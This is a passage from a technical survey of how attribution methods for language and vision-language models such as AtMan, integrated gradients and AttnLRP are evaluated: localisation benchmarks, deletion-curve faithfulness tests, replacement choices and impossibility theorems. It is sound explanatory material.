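The text benchmark was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a span of words that people marked in the paragraph. Deiseroth and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, the paragraph followed by the question, and scored the paragraph's tokens for their influence on the answer.

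On average, a paragraph had 152.7 tokens and an answer had 3.4, so a uniform map has a precision of about 2 per cent. The "middle half" columns give the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the results:

| | Precision | Precision, middle half | Recall | Recall, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 81.8 | 93.4 | 100 |
| Chefer's method | 72.7 | 77.5 | 96.6 | 100 |
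| Input times gradient | 51.7 | 61.4 | 91.8 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 49.5 | 87.1 | 98.6 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | | 53.4 | |
| Uniform map | about 2 | | 100 | 100 |

All the methods did far better than the uniform map. If we treat the averages as coming from a single paragraph, AtMan and Chefer's method both gave a marked token roughly 120 times the score of an unmarked one. The factor was between 40 and 50 for the two simpler gradient methods and about 13 for rollout. So the methods do score the answer above the rest of the passage, and comparing them with the uniform map makes the result look stronger.

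AtMan's mean precision is only one point higher than that of Chefer's method, although Deiseroth and colleagues write that AtMan "thoroughly outperforms" all earlier approaches on this measure. With so many questions, chance alone probably wouldn't produce that gap, but a small difference in how they implemented either method easily could.

AtMan's lead is larger in the middle half, at 4.3 points. This means Chefer's method led by 67.9 to 65.6 in the other half, which combines each method's best and worst quarters. The best quarter leaves little room for improvement, so AtMan probably scored lower in its worst quarter than Chefer's method did in its own.

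The recall figures are harder to interpret. The AtMan paper attributes the high values partly to the short answers. This makes sense for one-token answers, where recall is 100 per cent whenever that token has the top score. But a mean of 100 in the middle half requires a recall of practically 100 for at least three quarters of the questions. Under the published formula, every token of the marked answer would have to tie for the highest score in the paragraph, which is very unlikely for continuous scores when answers average 3.4 tokens. The software may have scored each answer as a unit instead of following the formula. The paper also counts the middle-half recall as a win for AtMan, although three methods tie.

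### Objects in photographs

For images, Deiseroth and colleagues used OpenImages, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They left out small and elongated pictures and took up to 200 images for each of 350 kinds of object, for a total of 27,871 examples. They tested the methods on MAGMA-6B, which adds image input to a language model through small extra layers called adapters. They gave the model each image as 144 tokens, along with the words "This is a picture of". The methods then estimated how much each image token contributed to the model's prediction of the object's name.

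The comparison also included GradCAM, a gradient method designed for convolutional networks, an older type of image model. The last column is derived from the precision and the marked share, again treating the averages as if they came from one image:

| | Precision | Precision, middle half | Score of a marked patch relative to an unmarked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 65.5 | 70.2 | 1.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.5 | 60.6 | 1.20 |
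| Input times gradient | 59.1 | 59.0 | 1.14 |
| Chefer's method | 58.3 | 57.8 | 1.10 |
| Uniform map | 56 | | 1 |
| GradCAM | 55.2 | 54.3 | 0.97 |

The marked objects covered 56 per cent of the image on average, so a precision of 58.3 is only 2.3 points better than a method with no information would achieve. GradCAM scored slightly lower. AtMan clearly did best, but its average marked patch scored only about one and a half times as much as an unmarked one, compared with a factor of 120 for the words on SQuAD. AtMan's precision on the two benchmarks differs by only eight points, so without the baselines it would appear to have done about equally well on both.

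Even a baseline of 56 per cent may be too low. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a fixed map that favours the central patches would probably beat it without using the model. A good control would compare the map for one object with the outline of another in the same picture. Deiseroth and colleagues give a few examples of maps for two targets in one image, such as "bear" and "birthday". For "birthday", Chefer's method highlighted more details, such as the decorations, but it also did so to some extent for "bear".

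The other methods' results depended heavily on the set-up. In the first version of the paper, integrated gradients had a precision of 46.1 and input times gradient 38.0, because Deiseroth and colleagues had calculated the scores for individual pixels. Calculating them for image tokens raised the precision to 60.5 and 59.1. Chefer's method rose from 49.9, which is below the uniform map, to 58.3. AtMan stayed at 65.5, so its lead over Chefer's method shrank from 15.6 points to 7.2. Deiseroth and colleagues say they used the other methods' code as they found it and may have missed improvements.

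Recall was low for every method: 15.7 for AtMan, 11.7 for Chefer's method, 10.8 for input times gradient and 10.7 for integrated gradients. A recall of 15.7 means that the marked patches had, on average, about 16 per cent of the score of the highest patch, not that AtMan missed 84 per cent of the object. A sharp peak in the map lowers recall, and adding the same amount to every score would raise it. But that would also move precision towards 56 per cent, so a flatter map can't explain why AtMan did better on both measures.

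The appendix gives AtMan's mean recall as 13.7 instead of 15.7. The lower figure comes from the first version and is probably an error. Both versions report a mean of 19.7 for the middle half, so the top quarter must average at least 19.7. Even if recall were zero throughout the bottom quarter, the overall mean would be at least 14.8.

### Tuning on the test dataset

Deiseroth and colleagues chose AtMan's settings using photographs from OpenImages, the same dataset as the benchmark, and they don't mention excluding those photographs from the test. They had only two settings to choose, so AtMan is unlikely to have overfitted to particular images. Its greater advantage is that they tuned it for this kind of picture and this measure, but didn't do the same for the other methods.

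In the first version of the paper, precision ranged from 0.54 to 0.65 across the combinations of settings. It never exceeded 0.59 when AtMan did not also suppress similar tokens. These figures come from a sample and an earlier formula for the similar tokens, so they are only roughly comparable with the final results. But they suggest that single-token AtMan does little better than a uniform map on these photographs and no better than integrated gradients. If so, AtMan's lead comes from grouping similar patches.

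A localisation test favours methods that group similar patches, because people outline the whole object even if the model relied on only a few patches of it. Averaging integrated gradients scores over similar patches might therefore improve the method's precision on such a test, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

The SQuAD result is better evidence in this respect, since Deiseroth and colleagues didn't tune AtMan on text.

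### Larger models, BLIP and GQA

Deiseroth and colleagues also ran the photograph test on two larger versions of MAGMA and on BLIP, which has separate encoders for the image and the question and a decoder for the answer. In BLIP, they applied both methods only to the image encoder.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA-6B | AtMan | 65.5 | 15.7 |
| MAGMA-13B | AtMan | 64.8 | 14.6 |
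| MAGMA-30B | AtMan | 63.6 | 13.6 |
| BLIP | AtMan | 64.6 | 26.4 |
| BLIP | Chefer's method | 59.7 | 20.2 |

MAGMA's adapters might have put the gradient methods at a disadvantage, so the result on BLIP, which has no adapters, is a useful check. Chefer's method did somewhat better on BLIP than on MAGMA, but AtMan was still about five points ahead. AtMan scored 8.6 points above the uniform map's 56 per cent, and Chefer's method scored 3.7 points above it.

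Deiseroth and colleagues also argue that the models must still process the information about each token mainly at that token's own position, since AtMan relies on this assumption and works well. But if most of AtMan's lead comes from suppressing similar patches together, the lead is only weak evidence about what happens at any single position.

GQA is a harder dataset, with questions about the relations between objects in a picture. The user has to choose which word to explain, and the answer is not always the informative choice. When a question asked the model to count animals, AtMan highlighted them if the target was the word "animals" in the question, but not if it was the answer "two". For a GQA question that asks whether a man is riding a horse, when he is riding a bike, AtMan highlighted the man for one word of the prompt and the bike for another.

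In a preliminary test on 10,000 GQA questions, AtMan had a precision of 52.4 and a recall of 24.3 against boxes that people had drawn around the relevant objects. Integrated gradients had a precision of 33.3 and a recall of 27.0. The paper doesn't report how much of the image the boxes covered, so readers can't tell how much better either method did than a uniform map. AtMan's 19-point lead in precision is still large, and the slightly higher recall of integrated gradients could be due to a flatter map.

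### Agreement with people as evidence

A rationale is a piece of text that people have marked as supporting an answer. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) and *BAGEL* both treat agreement with rationales as a measure of plausibility. *BAGEL* objects to calling this agreement "accuracy" because the model may not have used what people marked, as in the Berlin example.

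With this problem in mind, Deiseroth and colleagues chose tasks that only require retrieving "obvious facts", so that they could test the attribution methods separately from the model's own interpretation of the input. This is reasonable because if the answer is in one place and the model gives it, there are few other places it could have come from, so a plausible attribution is likely to be faithful too.

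But the tasks don't fully rule out the model using information outside the marked answer or object. One SQuAD question is "In what country is Normandy located?", which GPT-J could probably answer without the passage. A model may recognise a polar bear partly from the snow around it, and a faithful map that highlighted the snow would lose precision. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark reports results for two versions of the correct region, the object the question is about and all the objects in the image. This makes the choice of region explicit but doesn't show which region the model used.

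The AtMan paper's example from SQuAD has the same ambiguity. For three questions about a paragraph on the Normans, AtMan recovered one marked answer completely, one partly and one not at all, although the words it highlighted for the third seemed related to the answer. The third result counts as a failure in a localisation test, but the highlighting could be correct if the model relied on those related words.

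The scores therefore depend on the model as well as the method. Deiseroth and colleagues found that AtMan works better on language models trained for chat, and suggest this is because such models have learned to rely on the input. If so, even a perfect attribution method would have lower precision on a model that doesn't use the passage.

When MAGMA grew from 6 to 30 billion parameters, AtMan's precision fell by about two points, while the model's own scores rose on two of three question-answering benchmarks. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more complex explanations, and say they don't expect agreement with people to grow with model size. The fall could also mean that AtMan is less faithful for larger models, or that settings chosen for one model suit another less well.

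In their closing remarks, Deiseroth and colleagues defend AtMan on different grounds. They say it faithfully shows which input changes the model's output, even if the result isn't what people expect. This claim is about how the intervention affects the output, so agreement with regions marked by people can't confirm it. The same argument would also justify a low score on their own benchmarks.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested human markings as if they were an attribution, using text classifiers on six datasets. It checked whether a model's prediction stayed the same when the model saw only the marked words, and whether it changed when those words were removed. The markings did not reliably pass either check, and the results varied greatly between models and between classes. An attribution that matched the markings exactly would therefore get a perfect localisation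 score but the same mixed results on these checks.

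## How faithfulness is measured

Most faithfulness tests remove tokens in the order of their scores and measure how the model's output changes, rather than relying on human annotations. If the scores are right, the prediction should degrade quickly when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first.

### Deletion curves and related measures

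A deletion curve plots the model's output for the target as tokens are removed, highest-scoring first. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines the test for images, where it is called pixel flipping. The test replaces the k most relevant features with a placeholder, records the output for every k, and computes the area under the curve. A smaller area is better. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scoring tokens first, so a larger area is better.

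Suppose the prompt is "Ben eats burgers and", the target is "fries", and each word adds a fixed amount to the output: 0.5 for "burgers", 0.2 for "eats", 0.1 for "and" and nothing for "Ben". Attribution A ranks the words in this order. Attribution B ranks them "eats", "burgers", "Ben", "and".

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, most important first | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
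| B, most important first | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| A, least important first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| B, least important first | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.48 |

The average is used in place of the area. A does better in both directions because its output falls faster when the important words are removed first and more slowly when they are removed last. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) combines the two directions into symmetric relevance gain, the least-first average minus the most-first average. A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.16. A random order scores zero on average, since reversing it produces another random order.

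Insertion adds no information here, because restoring A's words from the highest-ranked down produces outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which is A's least-first row in reverse. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) reports the same equivalence for its tests on text. The equivalence holds whenever removal and insertion use the same placeholder.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, are each measured at a single cut-off. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the top tokens, and sufficiency is how much of the output remains when only those tokens are kept. Some papers report sufficiency as a fall too, in which case lower is better. With one word as the cut-off, comprehensiveness is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. With two words, it is 0.7 for both, because "burgers" and "eats" are the top two words in both attributions.

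The step size can hide differences in the same way. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) covers images in ten equal steps, so the order of pixels within a step does not affect the result. These tests also use only the ranking, so an attribution can get a perfect score even if it greatly exaggerates the top token's importance.

Generated answers require a different measure of the output. Lan and colleagues computed symmetric relevance gain with perplexity (e to the power of the average cross-entropy) and with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording remains in the same order. Perplexity rises when important tokens are removed, so a good attribution has a *negative* gain when perplexity is used. ROUGE-L can miss the most important change. If only one word of a ten-word answer changes, from "Ankara" to "Newport", nine of the ten words still match.

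### Removal creates unfamiliar inputs

Deletion tests share this problem with perturbation methods. Once "eats" and "burgers" are deleted, the prompt is "Ben and", and a low probability for "fries" may partly reflect the broken input. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the most serious flaws of pixel flipping, the deletion test for images. The output fell both because information was missing and because the remaining pixels were isolated from each other, and a deletion curve does not separate the two effects.

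Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem for insertion than for deletion, because insertion starts with an input made up only of placeholders. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how far each altered image was from what an image classifier normally sees. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still far outside that range, whereas most of the deletion score came from steps where the image was still fairly normal. Insertion ranked attribution methods more consistently, but Picard and colleagues suspect this is only because it favours whichever method restores a recognisable image soonest.

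Comparing each attribution with a baseline that removes tokens in random order partly controls for the effect of unfamiliar inputs, since random removal creates them too. But the two methods can damage the input differently. If an attribution scores a whole phrase highly, the test removes that phrase first and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, while random removal leaves gaps throughout the sentence.

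Another approach is to train the model on altered inputs so that they become familiar. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) describes the shift in inputs as a major concern with tests that skip retraining. But retraining takes a lot of compute and produces a different model. If the test removes one mention of Ankara and retrains, the new model can learn to rely on the other mention. The test then measures how much information the remaining text contains rather than how well the attribution explains the original model.

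Blücher and colleagues instead measure how disruptive a removal is. They remove random patches of an image and record how much of the original class's probability remains. A steep fall means that the removal itself disrupts the model. They compared two image classifiers with the same architecture but different training. One became unreliable when flat patches of colour covered parts of the picture, while the other still recognised heavily covered pictures because it had been trained to ignore such patches. So how natural a removal looks to a person doesn't reliably predict whether it will disrupt the model.

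### The replacement affects the ranking

A test has to put something where the removed token was, or close the gap. Blücher and colleagues show how much this choice can matter with three attribution methods for images. They filled the gaps either with pieces of random training images or with content that a generative model painted in:

| Filling and order | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
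| Training images, most important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |
| Training images, least important first | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Painted in, most important first | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Painted in, least important first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |

Integrated gradients is the best or the worst of the three depending on the set-up, so reporting only one row can make it look like either.

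Picard and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in a linear model. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so a good attribution should rank x₂ first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 on average for x₁ and by 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ should come first. Input times gradient gives the first ranking and the plain gradient gives the second. The rankings differ because the two tests measure different changes, not because the model is too complicated to explain. More generally, they prove that input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion (covering one part at a time) are optimal for deletion with zeros, and that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for deletion with noise.

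Blücher and colleagues proposed symmetric relevance gain, the difference between the most-first and least-first curves, to make rankings of attribution methods depend less on how removed parts are replaced. Taking the difference cancels only effects that are equal on both curves, such as a harsh replacement lowering each by 0.1. With this measure, they found consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing parts of an image. Picard and colleagues then tested more attribution methods and a wider choice of replacements, and found that the rankings still depended somewhat on the replacement.

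A better replacement would remove the information without otherwise disrupting the model. None of the standard replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. They instead optimised an artificial image so that the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer are zero, which improved the trade-off between the two. One could optimise an embedding in the same way for text, though it wouldn't correspond to any word.

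Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over all of them. Their score for a prompt token is

log [ P(response | prompt) / Σ_w P(w | rest of prompt) · P(response | prompt with w) ]

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probability of w in that position given the words on both sides, so implausible replacements contribute very little. This probability is computed from the model's next-token probabilities using Bayes' rule.

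This is an elegant answer for a single token, but it doesn't extend easily to a deletion curve. With a vocabulary of 50,000, computing the average exactly takes 50,000 prompts for one removed token and 2.5 billion for two. The score also can't be high for a predictable token. If the rest of the prompt makes "burgers" 99 per cent likely, the original prompt gets 99 per cent of the weight in the average, so the score can be at most log(1/0.99), about 0.01, however much the response depends on the word.

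### Tests that remove tokens as a method does

A perturbation method has an advantage if the test uses the same perturbation. Leave-one-out is the clearest case, because it picks the token whose removal lowers the output most. No attribution can beat it on the first step of a deletion curve that removes tokens the same way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) says that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound in deletion tests that measure the change in probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing a token.

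Value Zeroing measures how far vectors inside a layer move, which needn't match the change in the output. Even leave-one-out is guaranteed to match that change only for the first token removed, because it never measures what happens when several tokens are missing.

Huang and Chan's deletion test counts how often the predicted label flips, which they expect to weaken any advantage a method gets from being tested with its own perturbation. But counting flips discards information about how far the label's probability falls. A fall from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't count, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. It seems better to repeat the test with a kind of removal that none of the compared methods uses, because a win only under a method's own perturbation is weak evidence about how the model works in general.

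The matching test is useful, though, to someone who wants to know which sentence to delete from a prompt. They should choose the method that best predicts the effect of deletion, and the match makes the test's result useful for that choice.

### Redundant evidence

Deletion curves handle redundancy better than leave-one-out because they remove tokens cumulatively. Suppose the input consists of the two mentions of Ankara and two filler words, and the output is 1 as long as one mention remains and 0 otherwise. An attribution that ranks both mentions first produces the curve 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.4. One that ranks one mention first and the other last produces 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, with a worse average of 0.8.

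The measures with a single cut-off can still fail. If the test removes only the top token, comprehensiveness is zero for every attribution. If it keeps only the top token, sufficiency is perfect for both attributions, although one ranks the second mention last. Comprehensiveness therefore needs a cut-off large enough to include all the copies, and sufficiency can't show whether an attribution ranks them all highly.

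Removing larger units partly solves the problem of redundant information. Blücher and colleagues treat groups of neighbouring pixels as single features because neighbours share information. In text, this means removing a sentence at a time, which doesn't help if the same information appears in different sentences.

The harder problem is that the deletion test may score the wrong attribution higher, because it measures which tokens the model could have used rather than which ones it did use. Suppose the model used only the first mention and would use the second only if the first were deleted. An attribution that ignores the second mention would then correctly describe what the model did, but its symmetric relevance gain would be zero, the same as for random scores. An attribution that ranks both mentions first would have a gain of 0.4.

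### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

Zhao and Shan, who proposed ReAGent, evaluated it with a softer kind of removal. Instead of removing tokens strictly in order, their test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. It needs scores between 0 and 1. Huang and Chan describe the calculation as follows:

1. For each token i with score sᵢ, keep its embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise replace it with zeros.
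2. Compare the model's next-token probabilities with those for the full prompt, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Call the result D_keep.
3. Do the same with the probabilities reversed, so that high-scoring tokens are likely to disappear. Call this distance D_remove.
4. Zero all the embeddings to get a reference distance, D₀.

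The two measures are

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both. Unlike a deletion curve, they depend on the sizes of the attribution scores as well as their order.

The method probably doesn't achieve its aim of avoiding the unnatural inputs that hard removal creates. In the version Huang and Chan describe, every sampled prompt still has some embeddings intact and the others set entirely to zero. The removal is soft only in that the tokens are chosen at random. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

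They also found a more basic flaw. A method with higher scores on average keeps more words, and keeping more words makes it easier to preserve the output. Their results for film reviews from IMDb with Llama show the effect:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
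| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores beat every method on Soft-NS except Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own method and kept three times as many words as the gradient methods. Soft-NS can't be used to compare methods, because it ranks random scores above integrated gradients for keeping more words. The pattern is less clear for Soft-NC, where random scores rank in the middle and all the values are tiny.

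The correction is to raise a method's scores to a power α, chosen separately for each input so that the average score equals a fixed target π. In this example, both methods should keep 45 per cent of four tokens:

| | Original scores | Expected tokens kept | α | Adjusted scores | Expected tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.81, 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.8 |
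| Method B | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.81, 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 | 1.8 |

Raising the scores to a power changes the gaps between them but never their order. In the comprehensiveness version, the same target sets the share that the test removes. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples for each target, and report the area under the curve.

The correction can't raise a score of exactly zero, because zero stays zero under any positive power. If a method gives zero to 70 per cent of the tokens, its average can't exceed 0.3, so it can't reach higher target averages. Methods that set negative scores to zero may have this problem. Scores that count as evidence against the target output also have to be removed or have their sign changed before the calculation starts, because a probability can't be negative.

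After the correction, random scores averaged over five datasets came last on sufficiency for both models, as they should. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three established methods with one model and two with the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half. Huang and Chan can't say whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. Until someone separates these explanations, a small difference in comprehensiveness is weak evidence about faithfulness.

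Dividing by the reference distance also causes trouble because the ratio has no upper limit, so one dataset with high ratios can dominate an average over several. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, the areas for one model ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, which means that removing some of the tokens moved the output further than removing all of them.

### Fixed and recomputed attention

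When a test zeroes an embedding, the model normally recomputes its attention weights and may attend more to other tokens. Huang and Chan call this dynamic routing. They run their measures both this way and with fixed routing, where the model reuses the attention weights from the full prompt.

Whether attention is fixed or recomputed matters when evidence is redundant. Suppose a prompt mentions "Ankara" twice and a head puts 0.9 of its attention weight on the first mention. If the test zeroes that mention and recomputes the attention, the head can attend to the second mention instead, which preserves the answer. With fixed attention, the head still puts 0.9 of its weight on the zeroed position, so the answer becomes less likely. Fixed attention therefore comes closer to measuring what the model used for this answer, while recomputed attention comes closer to measuring what the model needed.

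But fixed attention can miss the importance of tokens that direct attention to other tokens, such as "Newport County" in the question. The head still attends to "Ankara" after the test zeroes "Newport County", so those words can seem unimportant. The protocol also combines attention from one prompt with values from another, which the model would never do by itself. It probably favours methods that also hold the attention weights fixed, such as Value Zeroing and CP-LRP.

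### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that appeared in *PNAS* in 2024, prove that some attributions can't reliably answer certain questions about a model. Their result covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the output minus the average output on a baseline.
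- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score is what the method would give for its function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature shifts slightly from its actual value, for example whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside that small range, which is almost always true. It also assumes that the model class can combine any behaviour inside the range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

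A single feature is enough to see why the result holds. Let the actual value be 1 and the baseline 0, and take two models:

| | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising the feature slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| g(x) = 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the outputs at 1 and at 0, which is 1 for both models, so a user who sees only the score can't tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for *any* score and *any* local behaviour, there is a model that has both, with any number of features.

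The theorem concerns a test that uses the attribution score to decide which of two possible behaviours a model has. The test's sensitivity is how often it detects one behaviour, and its specificity is how often it correctly recognises the other, each measured for the worst possible model. By the theorem, specificity can't exceed 1 minus sensitivity. A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

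Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in models other than the worst possible one, which matters because trained networks might not fail as badly. In a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, a complete and linear score had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. On eight real datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to predict the effect of small changes. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

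The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, because it isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always be used to tell whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. AtMan isn't complete either, because leave-one-out scores needn't add up to any particular total, as the two mentions of Ankara showed. The theorems therefore don't apply to AtMan, but it could still be unreliable. DeltaTrace's scores add up to a measured difference in the output, so it has at least one of the two properties the theorems assume.

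The theorems are easy to overinterpret for text because they concern small changes to a continuous input, while people who use token attribution usually want to know what happens when a word is removed. Removing a word takes the input to the baseline, which lies outside the range of small changes the theorems cover. But removal has a similar problem, since two tokens can have the same Shapley values whether either alone is enough to produce the output or both are needed.

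Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to test whether the model gives the same answer without a particular sentence, one would remove that sentence and run the model again.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, about features that carry overlapping information. If two features are nearly interchangeable, equally accurate models can rely on either one. A faithful ranking of the two then has to change from model to model, so any fixed ranking must be wrong about some models or leave the two features unranked. This is a problem for someone who wants to learn from a model which medical measurements matter. It's less of a problem for explaining one answer from one fixed language model, because the ranking doesn't need to hold for a retrained copy.

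### Tests with a known answer

Researchers who build the task themselves can know in advance which tokens matter, so they don't have to remove any to find out. Two examples described earlier are the word problems with distractor sentences that Walker and Ewetz used in 2025 and the synthetic retrieval tasks that Liang and colleagues used in 2026. These tests don't give the model unfamiliar inputs, don't require choosing a replacement for removed tokens, and don't favour any method's way of removing them. The designer can also prevent redundancy by stating each fact only once.

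Tests that compare attributions with a known rule can't avoid the possibility that the model has learned something different from the rule. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* trained networks to decide whether a proposed solution satisfies all the constraints of an optimisation problem. The correct rule jumps between yes and no at the boundary and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient should be zero away from the boundary. The trained network learned a smooth slope instead of the jump, and its gradients weren't zero. Those gradients are wrong for the rule but correct for the network. The experiment by Leemann and colleagues had the same complication, since their transformers never properly learned the word weights that had generated the data.

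Some benchmarks instead define correct attributions by statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, LRP and pixel flipping itself for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no such association. Suppose a model estimates the outdoor temperature from a sensor next to a warm machine, and a second sensor measures only the machine's heat. The second reading is unrelated to the weather, but the model subtracts it from the first to get the right answer. Giving the second sensor a score of zero would match its lack of association with the weather, but it would not be faithful to the model, which uses that reading.

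For language models, the most convincing design uses facts that the model can't know or that contradict what it has stored, like the passage that moves Newport County to Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", its own behaviour shows that the answer came from the passage, which neither a human marking nor the logic of the task can show. "Ankara" clearly has to rank high, but the design doesn't determine the correct scores for other tokens, such as "headquarters" or the name of the club in the question.

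In such a passage, researchers can also replace a word instead of deleting it, for example by changing "Ankara" to "Lagos", and check whether the answer changes. Both versions are ordinary sentences, so the result is unlikely to be due to unfamiliar input. This check works for names, numbers and dates, which have obvious substitutes, but a word like "not" has no equally natural substitute.

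## What head-to-head comparisons found

AtMan came first in Deiseroth and colleagues' tests of how well methods locate answers in passages and objects in photographs. Two later studies that tested a new method against AtMan both ranked AtMan below AttnLRP on almost every measure. Other recent comparisons leave AtMan out, but they show that the ranking of the better-known methods depends heavily on the model and the test.

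### AtMan in the AttnLRP experiments

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 and compared it with nine other methods. They ran deletion tests on Llama 2 7B for classifying film reviews from IMDB and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. They also used questions from SQuAD 2.0 to check how often the highest-scoring token belonged to the marked answer. They ran this test on Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL (an encoder-decoder with about 3 billion parameters), and included only questions that the model had answered correctly.

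The first two columns below give the symmetric relevance gain, where higher is better and random scores should get zero. The numbers in brackets measure how well the positive scores overlap with the marked answer, from 0 to 1.

| | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Answers, Mixtral | Answers, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% (0.72) | 94% (0.84) |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% (0.40) | 91% (0.83) |
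| Chefer's method | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% (0.40) | 94% (0.53) |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% (0.44) | 10% (0.16) |
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% (0.35) | 60% (0.39) |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 86% (0.83) | 88% (0.80) |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% (0.10) | 2% (0.08) |
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% (0.09) | 3% (0.08) |

AtMan did worse than random scores on film reviews. Removing the tokens it ranked highest did slightly less damage than removing the ones it ranked lowest. The margin of error is 0.05, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. AtMan also did poorly on an image classifier, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.80 for input times gradient and 6.19 for AttnLRP.

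It did much better at finding answers. Its overlap of 0.83 on Mixtral was the highest of any method, above AttnLRP's 0.72, although AttnLRP ranked an answer token first more often. Chefer's method usually found the answer too, but it also gave scores to much of the surrounding text, so its overlap was very low.

Achtibat and colleagues conclude that AtMan suits question answering but not classification or next-word prediction. Redundancy would explain part of this difference, because a film review tends to repeat its verdict, while the answer to a SQuAD question is usually in one place. In the BERT experiments by You and colleagues, leave-one-out scores also did much worse than AttnLRP on long reviews. Their gain was still clearly positive, so redundancy alone probably doesn't explain AtMan's below-random result. Another possible cause is that AtMan multiplies attention scores by 0.1, which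 increases the attention to a token wherever its score is negative.

Bad settings are a less likely explanation here, because Achtibat and colleagues searched for good AtMan settings on a subset of the data.

### AtMan against MACS

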